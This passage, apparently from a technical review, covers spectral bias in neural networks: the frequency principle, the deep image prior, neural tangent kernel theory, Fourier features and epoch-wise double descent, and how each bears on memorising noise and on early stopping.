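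A larger β increased the lowest held-out error when the noise was low-frequency, but made little difference when it was high-frequency. With high-frequency noise, the held-out error dipped early in training and then rose, and the dip was more pronounced at higher frequencies.

In a further experiment, Rahaman and colleagues linked the dip to the spectrum by splitting the network's output into eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, a similarity function that decreases with the distance between two inputs. These eigenfunctions resemble waves of increasing frequency, and the added noise was strongest in the highest-frequency ones. Around step 200, the network's spectrum matched that of the clean targets, and its error against them was lowest. After that, the training error kept falling while the error against the clean targets rose. They measured the error against the clean targets on the training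 images, so it does not include the extra error at new inputs.

These results support early stopping when the noise varies quickly from input to input. A network fits slow noise as readily as slow signal, so no stopping time separates the two. Independent label errors contain both fast and slow noise, because they spread evenly over all the modes. In the eight-point example, fitting the three slowest waves also fitted three eighths of the noise. With 1,000 points, it would fit only three thousandths. Spectral bias therefore gives less protection against noise when data are scarce, even if the network learns the modes in the same order.

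### The frequency principle

At almost the same time, Xu, Zhang and Xiao independently found the same order of learning. Their paper, *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018), reported it for networks with one to tens of hidden layers, two kinds of unit, and several versions of gradient descent. They called it the frequency principle.

One of their experiments shows memorisation in the frequency domain especially clearly. The target was sin(x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The network trained on 300 points between −10 and 10, and the test set had 6,000. Training error fell to a very small value, while test error fell and then rose. The spectra of the training and test sets agreed only around the main low-frequency peak, and when test error was lowest, the network had captured little besides this peak. Test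 error then rose as the network fitted the higher frequencies, where noise dominated the training data.

Another experiment had no noise. The target was the line y = x, again rounded to multiples of 0.5, with 600 training points between −1 and 1. Xu and colleagues trained one network from small random weights (standard deviation 0.1) and another from large ones (standard deviation 10). Both fitted the training data well, but only the network with small initial weights did well on the test points. The other network's output fluctuated strongly between training points.

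Their explanation is that the training points do not constrain the highest frequencies, so any high-frequency variation in the initial network tends to survive training. The classical analysis of gradient descent assumes an initial prediction of zero, which has no such variation. Large initial weights also made it hard to see that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. Spectral bias therefore comes partly from the usual practice of starting from small weights, and two networks with equally small training residuals can differ greatly because they were initialised differently.

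In their 2019 paper on image classifiers, Xu and colleagues kept the original labels, objecting that Rahaman and colleagues had contaminated the MNIST labels by adding noise. They used two proxies for the frequency of a function. The first was a Fourier transform along a single direction, usually the one in which the images vary most. The second split the labels into a smooth part and a remainder. The smooth part is an average of the labels of nearby images, with closer images given more weight, and the remainder stands for the high frequencies. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the relative errors of the two parts.

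The error in the smooth part fell faster for every neighbourhood size they showed, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and for two networks on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network and the much deeper VGG16. Like the sine-wave experiments, these measurements used the training examples, so they describe the order in which the training residual disappears. Learning low frequencies first does not guarantee good generalisation. The convolutional network in their single-direction test on CIFAR-10 did so and finished with a training accuracy of 98% and a test accuracy of 72%.

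Some iterative methods fit fast components before slow ones. Xu and colleagues compared a network with the Jacobi method, which solves differential equations by repeatedly updating each grid point from its neighbours. On Poisson's equation, the network learned the slow components first and the Jacobi method the fast ones. Their formula for the Jacobi method implies that, on a grid of 1,000 intervals, 1,000 steps leave 99.5% of the error in the slowest mode and about 33% in the fifteenth. They suggested training a network briefly to get the slow part, then switching to the Jacobi method.

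The review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) reports that spectral bias also appears with quasi-Newton optimisers, which use estimates of the curvature of the error as well as its slope. It describes how including derivatives of the network's output in the training error can weaken the bias. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so high-frequency components count for more.

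Most of these papers showed the bias in plots without attaching a number to it. Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, proposed one. They choose a cutoff frequency that divides the target's variance into equal halves, measure the error below it (E_low) and above it (E_high), and define

spectral bias = (E_high − E_low)/(E_high + E_low).

A value of 0 means the error is split equally between the two halves, and a value near 1 means almost all the remaining error is at high frequencies. For a rapidly oscillating target with one input and 4,096 training points, the bias stayed at about 0.7 throughout training, so about 85% of the error was in the high half. A network that learned to predict the colours in a photograph from pixel coordinates had a bias above 0.8 for most of its training, so at least 90% of its error was in the high half. Both targets were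 free of noise. With noisy targets, the same calculation on the training residuals would count unfitted noise as high-frequency error, and a network could lower its measured bias by memorising the noise.

### One noisy picture

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) trained a convolutional network with about two million parameters on a single damaged photograph and no other images. The input was a fixed array of random numbers, and gradient descent adjusted the parameters, which also started out random, until the output resembled the photograph.

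Ulyanov and colleagues first compared four targets: a natural photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network reproduced the first two much faster than the others. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the pixels, so the arrangement must account for the difference between the original and shuffled photographs. They describe the network as having "high impedance" to noise, meaning that it can reproduce noise but needs much longer training to do so.

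The network can therefore filter out noise if training stops early enough. On nine standard colour images with noise of standard deviation 25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the noisy versions have a mean squared error of 625. After 1,800 steps, the network's output had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.22 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 78, an eighth of the original. Averaging the outputs from the later steps and from two runs raised the ratio to 31.00, an error of about 52. BM3D, a leading hand-designed method, scored 31.42. If training continued until the network matched the noisy image exactly, the error against the clean image would return to 625. The network also removed the blocky artefacts from a JPEG-compressed photograph after 2,400 steps, but had reproduced them after 50,000.

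The main practical difficulty is choosing when to stop training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, write that the method's usefulness "hinges on early stopping". Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, show that a second copy of the same picture with independent noise is enough to stop at a nearly optimal time. The second copy works like held-out data. The network has never been fitted to its noise, so the expected squared error against that copy is the error against the clean picture plus the noise variance. The variance doesn't change during training, so the two errors are lowest at the same step. This relation doesn't hold for the copy used in training. Huang and colleagues report that their methods outperform earlier stopping rules in photograph restoration and medical imaging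 without an accurate estimate of the noise level.

The deep image prior, often seen as an example of spectral bias, concerns spatial frequencies within an image. The network has only one input, so the experiment cannot measure how its output varies as the input changes. Ulyanov and colleagues attribute the early appearance of the picture during training to the structure of convolutional networks. When they tested networks on filling in missing parts of a picture, deeper networks did better, and some designs with connections that skip layers did much worse. The result is therefore evidence about a family of architectures and about natural images, and need not hold for other kinds of network.

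### Function frequency in image classifiers

The earlier experiments on function frequency mostly used small networks or simple targets. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues asked whether modern, accurate classifiers behave the same way. Besides using striped patterns to separate function frequency from spatial frequency, they perturbed CIFAR-10 labels with a wave that depended on the norm of the pixel vector, much as Rahaman and colleagues had done on MNIST. The wave controlled how much of each label's probability was taken from the correct class and spread equally across all ten classes. They compared the network's loss on clean and perturbed held-out labels to see how well it had learned the wave.

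All six networks learned low frequencies more readily than high ones. They learned the lowest almost immediately but had not learned the highest after 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more easily, and stronger weight decay made networks learn high frequencies later.

This method changes the training labels and requires a new network for every measurement, so they developed another that works on any trained classifier. They gradually blend one held-out image into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, and record the classifier's predictions at each step. A Fourier transform of the predictions gives the share of their variation above a fixed frequency. They tested the measure on artificial functions of known frequency, and it rose with frequency as expected. On CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 9,000 pairs from different classes.

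As training went on, the networks' predictions varied faster between images of different classes and more slowly between images of the same class. The difference was larger in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more training images, altered copies of the images, or training on the outputs of an earlier network. A good classifier gives nearly the same answer throughout a class and changes it abruptly at the boundary between classes, so its function has higher frequencies overall but lower ones around the examples of each class.

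The most accurate of the six networks, with a test accuracy of 95.8%, had more high-frequency variation between classes than the least accurate, at 89.4%. This complicates the idea that networks generalise well because they prefer smooth functions. A single frequency spectrum for the whole function would not show that the variation was between classes, where it was useful. "Low frequencies first" also describes training only on average, because within a class the networks moved towards lower frequencies as they learned.

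The experiments cannot establish that lower frequency within classes causes higher accuracy, because a better architecture or a longer training run changes many things besides frequency. Blending two photographs pixel by pixel also produces something like a double exposure, unlike the images that classifiers are usually given. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined ten networks on ImageNet. The gap between the two kinds of pair widened during training in all ten, but the variation within classes fell in some and rose in others.

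On CIFAR-10, all six networks showed more high-frequency variation within classes when they had fewer training images, as one would expect if each network were fitting its function to particular examples. But this variation can also reflect real diversity within a class. In most of the ImageNet networks it was greatest for the classes with the most varied images, which probably require a more complicated function. The measure alone therefore cannot show whether a network has memorised its examples or learned a diverse class.

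## 2018 to 2022: why gradient descent fits low frequencies first

The experiments showed the order in which networks learn frequencies, but not how long each frequency would take. Theorists found a way to predict this by studying very wide networks, which behave almost exactly like the linear models of early-stopping theory. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the similarity function that connects the two, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

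### The residual equation

Let f(x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the training residual on example i. The algebra is simplest if the training error is half the sum of the squared residuals, and if the steps of gradient descent are so small that the parameters move continuously. Theorists call this limit gradient flow. The parameters then follow

dθ/dt = Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ),

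where ∇f(xⱼ) lists the derivatives of the output on example j with respect to every parameter. Each example pushes the parameters in the direction that changes its own output fastest, in proportion to its residual. By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) rⱼ, with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the NTK. It is large when the same parameters have similar effects on the outputs for x and x′. The targets don't change during training, so applying this formula to the n training inputs gives

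dr/dt = −Kr,

where r is the list of n residuals and K is now the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs.

For a linear model, this is the continuous version of the update in early-stopping theory, with the derivatives ∇f(x) as the features. It is also exact for a neural network of any width, but K then depends on θ and so changes during training. If K were constant, the residual in a mode with eigenvalue λ would decay as e^(−λt), and all the results on early stopping for linear models would apply.

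The equation also implies that the training error falls at the rate Σλᵢrᵢ², where rᵢ is now the residual along mode i. If the error is still large but has almost stopped falling, the remaining residual must be in modes with small eigenvalues. This residual could be signal or noise.

### Why wide networks keep K nearly fixed

Jacot and colleagues proved that K has a limit as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide. In this limit, K does not depend on the random initial parameters and stays constant during training.

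A simple network shows why. It adds up the outputs of m ReLU units, each with its own trainable input weights w and a fixed sign of +1 or −1, and divides the sum by √m. The derivative of the output with respect to one unit's weights is ±x/√m if the unit is active on x (w · x > 0) and zero otherwise. K(x, x′) is therefore x · x′ times the share of units that are active on both inputs. With many random units, this share is close to (π − φ)/2π, where φ is the angle between the inputs. It is a half for identical inputs, a quarter for perpendicular ones, and zero for opposite ones.

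Training changes this share only by switching units on or off for some inputs. Each unit's weights move by order 1/√m, so in a wide network very few units switch. The output can still change substantially because all m units contribute, each changing it by about 1/m.

In practice, K stays nearly fixed only if the network is quite wide. Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps and found that K grew noticeably when the layers had 500 units but hardly changed when they had 10,000. They also computed the leading modes of K for 512 handwritten digits from MNIST. The largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a nearly constant function, and the next was 0.00108, so the network should learn the average target about 42 times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another. When the target differed from the initial output only along the second mode, wider networks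 followed the predicted path more closely. Narrower networks appeared to converge faster, perhaps because their K had grown.

The theory also covers inputs outside the training set. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, write the prediction for a new input x, for a network whose initial output is close to zero, as

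k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))y,

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. The part in brackets is the familiar early-stopping filter, and k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ extends the fitted values to the new input.

If the initial output isn't zero, the prediction has an extra random term. Jacot and colleagues showed that by the end of training, this term is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere, so it can't be detected from the training residuals. This term may explain why Xu and colleagues' network with large initial weights fitted every training point but fluctuated wildly in between.

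### Inputs on a circle

Working out which functions have large eigenvalues requires assumptions about the inputs. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) considered inputs spread evenly around a circle. The similarity between two inputs then depends only on the angle between them, so multiplying by K amounts to replacing each value of a function with a weighted average of the values around the circle, using the same symmetric weights at every point. This averaging changes the height of a sine or cosine wave but not its frequency or position, so these waves are the modes of K, and the factor by which each wave shrinks gives its eigenvalue.

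"The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies" (Basri et al., 2019) shows that, for a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer is trainable, the eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to 1/k² when k is odd and at least 3, and to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)² when k is even. Both are close to 1/k² at high frequencies. The time needed to learn a wave is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so it grows as k².

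The exponent comes from the derivatives that make up K. The derivative with respect to a unit's weights jumps where the unit switches on, and the Fourier amplitudes of a jump fall as 1/k. K multiplies two such derivatives, which gives 1/k².

By this rule, frequency 10 should take 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1. The full formula gives a larger ratio because frequency 1 has an unusually large eigenvalue.

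| Frequency | Time by the k² rule, relative to frequency 1 | Time from the exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 56 |
| 10 | 100 | 217 |
| 30 | 900 | 2,004 |

From frequency 3 to frequency 30 the ratio is almost exactly 100.

Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one wave at a time, with 1,001 points, until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. Training time grew with frequency k as k^1.94 for both the two-layer network and a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and as k^2.11 for a network with ten hidden layers and skip connections. The lowest frequencies took slightly longer than predicted, so the gap between frequencies 1 and 10 was probably smaller than 217. In a classification task with a different loss function, the exponent was 2.34.

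The agreement is surprisingly good given that proofs of this kind need enormous networks. A later theorem by the same group covers deep networks, but the width it requires grows at least as the 24th power of the number of training examples, which is on the order of 10²⁴ units for ten examples.

The same eigenvalues give an upper bound on out-of-sample error when the targets have no noise. For a single wave of frequency k and n training examples, the bound is proportional to k/√n. A wave of ten times the frequency needs 100 times as many examples for the same bound, as well as 100 times as much training.

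### Bias terms, more dimensions and uneven data

Earlier theorists had left out the bias term, a trainable constant that each unit adds to its weighted input (unrelated to spectral bias). Basri and colleagues proved that this leaves a two-layer ReLU network unable to represent odd frequencies of 3 or more on the circle. Without a bias term, each unit outputs half of w · x plus half of |w · x|. The first part is a wave of frequency 1, and the second has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies.

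Such a network can still fit samples of a wave of odd frequency. Adjusting the output weights of a network with 2,000 units was enough to fit 51 samples of a wave of frequency 3 exactly. The network used only even frequencies, and its output between the samples was badly wrong. This is the same aliasing as in the eight-point example, except that here the architecture cannot represent the correct wave. Adding bias terms lets the network learn odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

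High frequencies take much longer to learn when inputs have more coordinates. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) give the time to learn frequency k as proportional to k^d for inputs with d coordinates, scaled to unit length and spread evenly over a sphere. Here k is the frequency of a spherical harmonic, the equivalent of a sine or cosine on a sphere. For three coordinates, the earlier experiments had measured exponents between 2.74 and 3.13. Depth doesn't change the exponent, but it makes the eigenvalues at low frequencies more similar, so a deep network learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5.

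The k^d law describes the high-frequency limit and is hard to apply to photographs. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that the number of clearly different low-frequency waves grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, while N examples can distinguish at most N of them. Even low frequencies are therefore aliased on a small set of images. Like Rahaman and colleagues, they instead use the modes of a similarity function on the actual examples.

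Real inputs also cluster. For a circle divided into regions of constant density, Basri and colleagues proved that each mode is a wave whose frequency in each region is proportional to the square root of the density there. Learning a wave of frequency k in a region of density p takes time proportional to k²/p. When they trained a network on regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, it learned the two denser regions 1.96 and 3.89 times as fast as the sparsest. The proof covers only the circle. On a sphere, density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 produced speed ratios of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, a shortfall they attribute to uneven sampling.

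Early stopping works less well when training examples are unevenly distributed, because a single stopping time may not suit both dense and sparse regions. Suppose the signal varies slowly everywhere, the noise varies quickly, and one region has 100 times as many examples as another. For inputs on a circle, by the time the network has learned the signal in the sparse region, it has also fitted noise in the dense region at up to ten times the signal's frequency.

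Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, change the loss to compensate for unevenly spread data. They weight each example by roughly the volume of input space it represents, so isolated examples count for more. They show that the theory for evenly spread data then holds approximately. The loss can also weight the squared residual at each frequency k. A weight of about k^d cancels the k^d slowdown in learning, and a higher power of k reverses the order in which frequencies are learned. Whether low frequencies are learned first therefore depends on the network, data and loss, not on gradient descent alone.

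### Activation functions

Changing the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted input into its output) can also remove the bias. Hong and colleagues analysed n ReLU units spaced equally along a line, with only the output weights trainable. The largest eigenvalue exceeds the smallest by a factor of order n⁴, or about a hundred million for 100 units. The bias is stronger here than in the circle problem because the derivative of the network's output with respect to each trainable weight is a ReLU function, which has a corner but no jump. The Fourier amplitudes of a corner fall as 1/k², so the eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴.

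They then replaced ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. If each hat is about as narrow as the spacing between units, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue stays bounded however many units there are. A ReLU unit stays on for every input to its right, so neighbouring units are nearly interchangeable and the network can easily change its output over long stretches at once, whereas a narrow hat affects the output only in its immediate surroundings.

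When trained on the target sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), networks with ReLU or tanh units learned the lowest-frequency wave first, while a network with Hat units showed no such order. The Hat network's initial weights were eight times as large, which can hide the bias by itself, but the eigenvalue calculation independently predicted the same result.

Smooth activation functions, such as tanh, make the bias stronger in the kernel regime. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* reports that the gap between low and high frequencies is polynomial in the frequency for ReLU and exponential for smooth functions.

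Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which Hat networks classified images more accurately than ReLU networks. This casts some doubt on the view that networks generalise because they are biased towards low frequencies, although image classifiers have many inputs and the results on spectral bias in Hat networks come mostly from problems with one or two inputs.

### Explanations that do not need a fixed kernel

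Rahaman and colleagues had offered an explanation that doesn't involve K. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. From this, they derived an upper bound on the network's Fourier amplitude at each frequency k. The bound falls at least as fast as 1/k², and much faster in most directions. It is proportional to the number of regions and to the network's steepest slope, which is at most the product of the weight matrices' norms. Gradient descent increases these norms gradually, so the bound on high-frequency amplitudes also rises gradually. In their experiment with ten sine waves, the norms did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies.

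The argument holds for ReLU networks of any width and depth, including those in which K changes a lot. But it gives only an upper bound, not a rate, so it doesn't predict how long a network will take to learn frequency 10. A network well below the bound could in principle learn frequencies in any order. The argument also assumes that the network starts out flatter than the target, so it doesn't cover networks with large initial weights.

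In 2018, Xu proposed a different explanation for sigmoid units, which switch smoothly from 0 to 1. Rahaman and colleagues describe it as an analysis of two-layer networks based on the sigmoid's spectrum. The Fourier amplitudes of a sigmoid fall exponentially with frequency, and the gradient for a unit's output weight responds to each frequency in the residual in proportion to the unit's amplitude at that frequency. For an input weight of 1, a sigmoid's amplitude is about 287,000 times smaller for sin(5x) than for sin(x). For an input weight of 10, the sigmoid is much steeper and the ratio is only about 7. The bias toward low frequencies is therefore stronger when the initial weights are smaller, as Xu and colleagues found in their experiments. This explanation doesn't depend on a very wide network or a fixed kernel, but it doesn't carry over directly to ReLU, whose amplitudes fall much more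 slowly.

The kernel account is the only one that gives learning times, and it gives them only for networks whose K barely changes.

### Fourier features: a test of whether the bias helps

If spectral bias protects networks from overfitting, weakening it with everything else unchanged should raise out-of-sample error. Tancik and colleagues provided a test of this, although their aim was to make networks learn fine detail. They studied networks that map coordinates, such as a pixel's position, to a colour. Fine detail corresponds to high frequencies in the function such a network learns, so an ordinary network produces a blurred output.

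To fix this, they replaced each coordinate v with a list of sines and cosines, aⱼ sin(2πbⱼv) and aⱼ cos(2πbⱼv), before passing it to the network. The similarity between two such lists depends only on the distance between the original positions, and so does the resulting K. Larger amplitudes aⱼ at high frequencies bⱼ give K larger eigenvalues there, so the network learns fine detail faster.

One experiment sampled a random curve at 256 evenly spaced points, using every eighth point for training and the rest for testing. The 32 training targets had no noise. The input waves had frequencies 1 to 16 and amplitudes 1/j^p, so a smaller p meant stronger high frequencies and a weaker spectral bias. The training error fell steadily as p decreased, but the test error was lowest at p = 1 and rose for smaller values. With p = 1, the kernel had enough power at the frequencies in the curve but little above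 them.

Since there was no noise to memorise, the overfitting consisted of errors between the training points. As K gives more weight to high frequencies, each training example influences a smaller neighbourhood. In the extreme case, where the similarity between any two different inputs is zero, the network fits every training target at the same speed and its predictions everywhere else stay at their initial values, like the lookup table described in the introduction. A network needs some preference among frequencies to predict anything between the training points.

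Too strong a preference is just as harmful. Tancik and colleagues trained on a quarter of the pixels in photographs and tested on another set of the same size. They drew the frequencies bⱼ at random and varied their standard deviation. Small standard deviations produced oversmoothed images, large ones produced noisy images, and 10 worked best. Well-chosen random frequencies raised the average peak signal-to-noise ratio from 19.32 to 25.57 decibels, cutting the squared error to roughly a quarter. For images of text, which have sharp edges, the ratio rose from 18.40 to 30.47 decibels. Across the families of distributions they tried, the test error depended almost entirely on the standard deviation.

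The best setting also depended on the task. For reconstructing images from 20 simulated X-ray projections, the best standard deviations were 4 and 5. This is consistent with fewer measurements supporting fewer frequencies, though the images also differed.

The standard deviation could not be chosen from training error. When it was too small, training and test error were similar, and when it was too large, test error rose while training error fell almost to the limit of numerical precision. Tancik and colleagues therefore chose it using separate images. They also tried training the frequencies along with the network's weights, using gradient descent, but the frequencies barely changed and the results did not improve.

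In these experiments, spectral bias helps generalisation when the frequencies it favours match those of the target, and hurts it when they are too low. The experiments used inputs with one to three coordinates and fairly dense samples, so they show little about classifiers with thousands of input coordinates and few training examples.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) treats low-frequency bias as a special case. It finds that, for very deep networks in the fixed-kernel regime, the modes of the kernel K align with the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of its variation. In an example where the inputs are random waves, the kernel favours low frequencies when the waves' frequencies are centred on zero. If they are centred on another frequency, the kernel favours that one.

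### When the kernel changes

In most practical networks, K changes during training because the hidden layers learn new features of the data. The fixed-kernel account leaves out this process, called feature learning. When K changes, its initial modes and eigenvalues no longer determine the order of learning.

Several studies have found that K becomes more aligned with the task during training. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that K's leading modes align with the target, but considers the reason largely an open question. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that training at the "edge of stability", where the steps are so large that gradient descent is only just stable, strengthens this alignment. It explains the mechanism in detail only for two-layer linear networks.

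Feature learning can help a network learn modes that a fixed kernel would learn very slowly. *Spectral Reach* (2026) compares fully trainable models with models in which only the last layer is trainable. The fully trainable models learned more of the modes with small eigenvalues, and the spectrum of K kept changing as they did so.

Changes in K can also strengthen the bias towards low frequencies. Kalvankar's master's thesis, *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), returned to a two-layer ReLU network with inputs on a circle. When K was fixed at its initial value, a network of limited width differed from the theory by only a small amount, proportional to 1/√m. When K could change, narrow networks reached a lower training error by strengthening their lowest-frequency components. The studies' results don't necessarily conflict, since the models and targets were very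 different, but they show that there is no general rule yet for which frequencies gain when K changes.

Feature learning also undermines the classical correction for optimism. With a fixed K, the effective degrees of freedom depend only on the inputs and the training time. If K adapts to the targets, it also adapts to their noise, and the fit is no longer linear in the targets. In the extreme case, the vector of targets, noise included, would become the leading mode of K, and gradient descent would fit all of it at a single speed. The formula would give about one degree of freedom and an optimism of 2σ²/n, although the true value would be close to 2σ².

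## 2019 to 2023: when memorised noise does little harm

Several results from 2019 to 2023 show that training a network until it memorises noise does not always harm its predictions in the end. In some, further training undid the damage that memorisation had caused. In others, models fitted every noisy target exactly and still predicted almost as well as possible. These results are exceptions to the rule, suggested by spectral bias and early-stopping theory, that training should stop before a network fits high frequencies because it generalises from low frequencies and memorises through high ones.

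### Epoch-wise double descent

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers for much longer than usual. They trained one of these, a standard 18-layer convolutional network called ResNet18, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 after giving 20% of the photographs a random wrong label. Its error on new photographs fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again, a pattern they called epoch-wise double descent.

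Only large networks behaved like this. Medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set, had the classical U-shaped error curve and did best when stopped early. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the training set and improved throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues explained all three cases with one quantity, the effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. Longer training raises it. They hypothesised that extra training always helps when this number is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may hurt when the two are close. They had no principled definition of "well below" or "well above", so the hypothesis does not give a stopping time.

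Their intuition is that a network barely able to fit the data has essentially one way to do so, and wrong labels distort that solution everywhere. A larger or longer-trained network has many ways to fit the data, and gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels with less damage elsewhere.

Epoch-wise double descent depends heavily on label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find it in any setting they tested with the original labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of random labels from 0 to 10%. With no random labels, the test error fell steadily at every network width. With 10%, wide networks showed strong double descent, but the first minimum was lower than the second, so stopping early was better. With 2.5 to 5%, the lowest error came at the very end of training, so it was better not to stop early.

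A linear model can also produce this curve, as Baldi and Chauvin's analysis of linear networks already implied. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the curve as the sum of two U-shaped error curves with minima at different times, and finds it in models with fewer parameters than examples as well as in models with more. A small change to the hundred-point example from early-stopping theory shows how this works. Five modes now have eigenvalue 1, ninety have eigenvalue 0.01, and five have eigenvalue 0.0001. The ninety contain only noise, with variance 1. The fast group of five and the slow group of five each contain signal that contributes 1.5 to the average squared target. The step size is still 0.5.

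| Step | Training error | Error on fresh targets, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 2.55 |
| 1,000 | 1.40 | 3.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The model learns the fast signal, then the noise, then the slow signal, so stopping when the test error first rises would miss the better model at the end of training. But at the peak of the second curve, this model still has a large training residual, all of it in the slow modes. In the deep networks, the peak comes when the training error is close to zero, so slowly learned signal may not fully explain it.

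Since 2025, researchers have mostly argued that double descent is less mysterious and less common than it first seemed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent with model size to work by Manfred Opper three decades earlier, and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet18. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language and vision models improve with size, perhaps because early stopping removes it. Label noise may not be the only trigger. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports epoch-wise double descent in networks that sort simulated particle collisions into four types, when some types were much more common than others. The same networks trained on equal numbers of each type did not show it. Dataset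 size may also explain the difference, because the unequal dataset had 7 million collisions and the equal one had 800,000.

### High frequencies that rise and then shrink

The second descent would be puzzling if networks only ever added higher frequencies, because more high-frequency detail should mean more memorised noise. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, therefore measured the frequency of the learned function throughout training. They trained VGG and ResNet convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on the photograph datasets SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after shuffling the labels of 10% of the training images.

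At each epoch they picked 500 training images and a random direction in pixel space for each. They recorded the network's output at 128 evenly spaced points on a straight line through each image in that direction, extending 0.5 to either side, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The outputs were logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. They took a Fourier transform of each class's scores to get the energy (squared amplitude) at each frequency. They then averaged the energies over images and classes and divided by the total, so that scaling up all of a network's scores would not change the result.

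The procedure uses no labels and covers only a tiny neighbourhood of each image. A distance of 0.5 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR photograph changes a typical value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The procedure therefore measures how fast the scores vary when a training image changes almost imperceptibly.

Early in training the networks learned low frequencies and the test error fell, while the error on the shuffled labels stayed high. The share of high-frequency energy then rose rapidly as the networks memorised the shuffled labels, and the test error rose a little. Around the start of the second descent, the share of high-frequency energy peaked and began to shrink, even though the networks still had the wrong labels memorised. The usual account of spectral bias, in which high frequencies only accumulate, describes the first two phases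 but not the last.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu used a toy problem to explain how a network can memorise noise and still lose high frequencies. The network had to tell apart two separate, perpendicular lines in three-dimensional space, given 51 points on each. They gave one point the wrong label. After training a small ReLU network, they computed its spectrum along the line containing the mislabelled point and along another line that crosses it at a right angle, where there were no other training points. Along the training line the network kept adding high frequencies, because a single wrong label is a sharp spike, which contains all frequencies. Along the crossing line its output became flatter once it had memorised the point. Accuracy fell slightly on the training line and kept rising off it.

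This suggests that the second descent comes from parts of the input space that the training examples do not cover. For real images, this explanation requires new photographs to lie off the surface on which the training photographs lie. That is plausible, but the toy problem cannot test it. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) supports the basic observation with a different measure, the size of the network's derivatives with respect to its input. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, it finds that this sensitivity also rises and falls during training when the network is large enough to interpolate.

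Zhang, Xiong and Wu also claimed that their spectrum, computed from the training images alone, can indicate the second descent. Unlike the training error, the spectrum is not part of the training objective, and it looked much the same on training and test images. They trained two networks on each dataset with 10% and 20% shuffled labels, running each setup five times, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the epoch at which the share of high frequencies peaked and the epoch at which the test error peaked. Some of this correlation probably reflects differences between datasets, since it pools all of them and both peaks may come later on harder ones.

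Someone deciding when to stop training wants to find the first minimum of the test error, but Zhang, Xiong and Wu found no direct connection between that epoch and the peak of the spectrum. The peak suggests that further training will reduce the test error from its worst point, but it doesn't show whether the error will fall below the first minimum.

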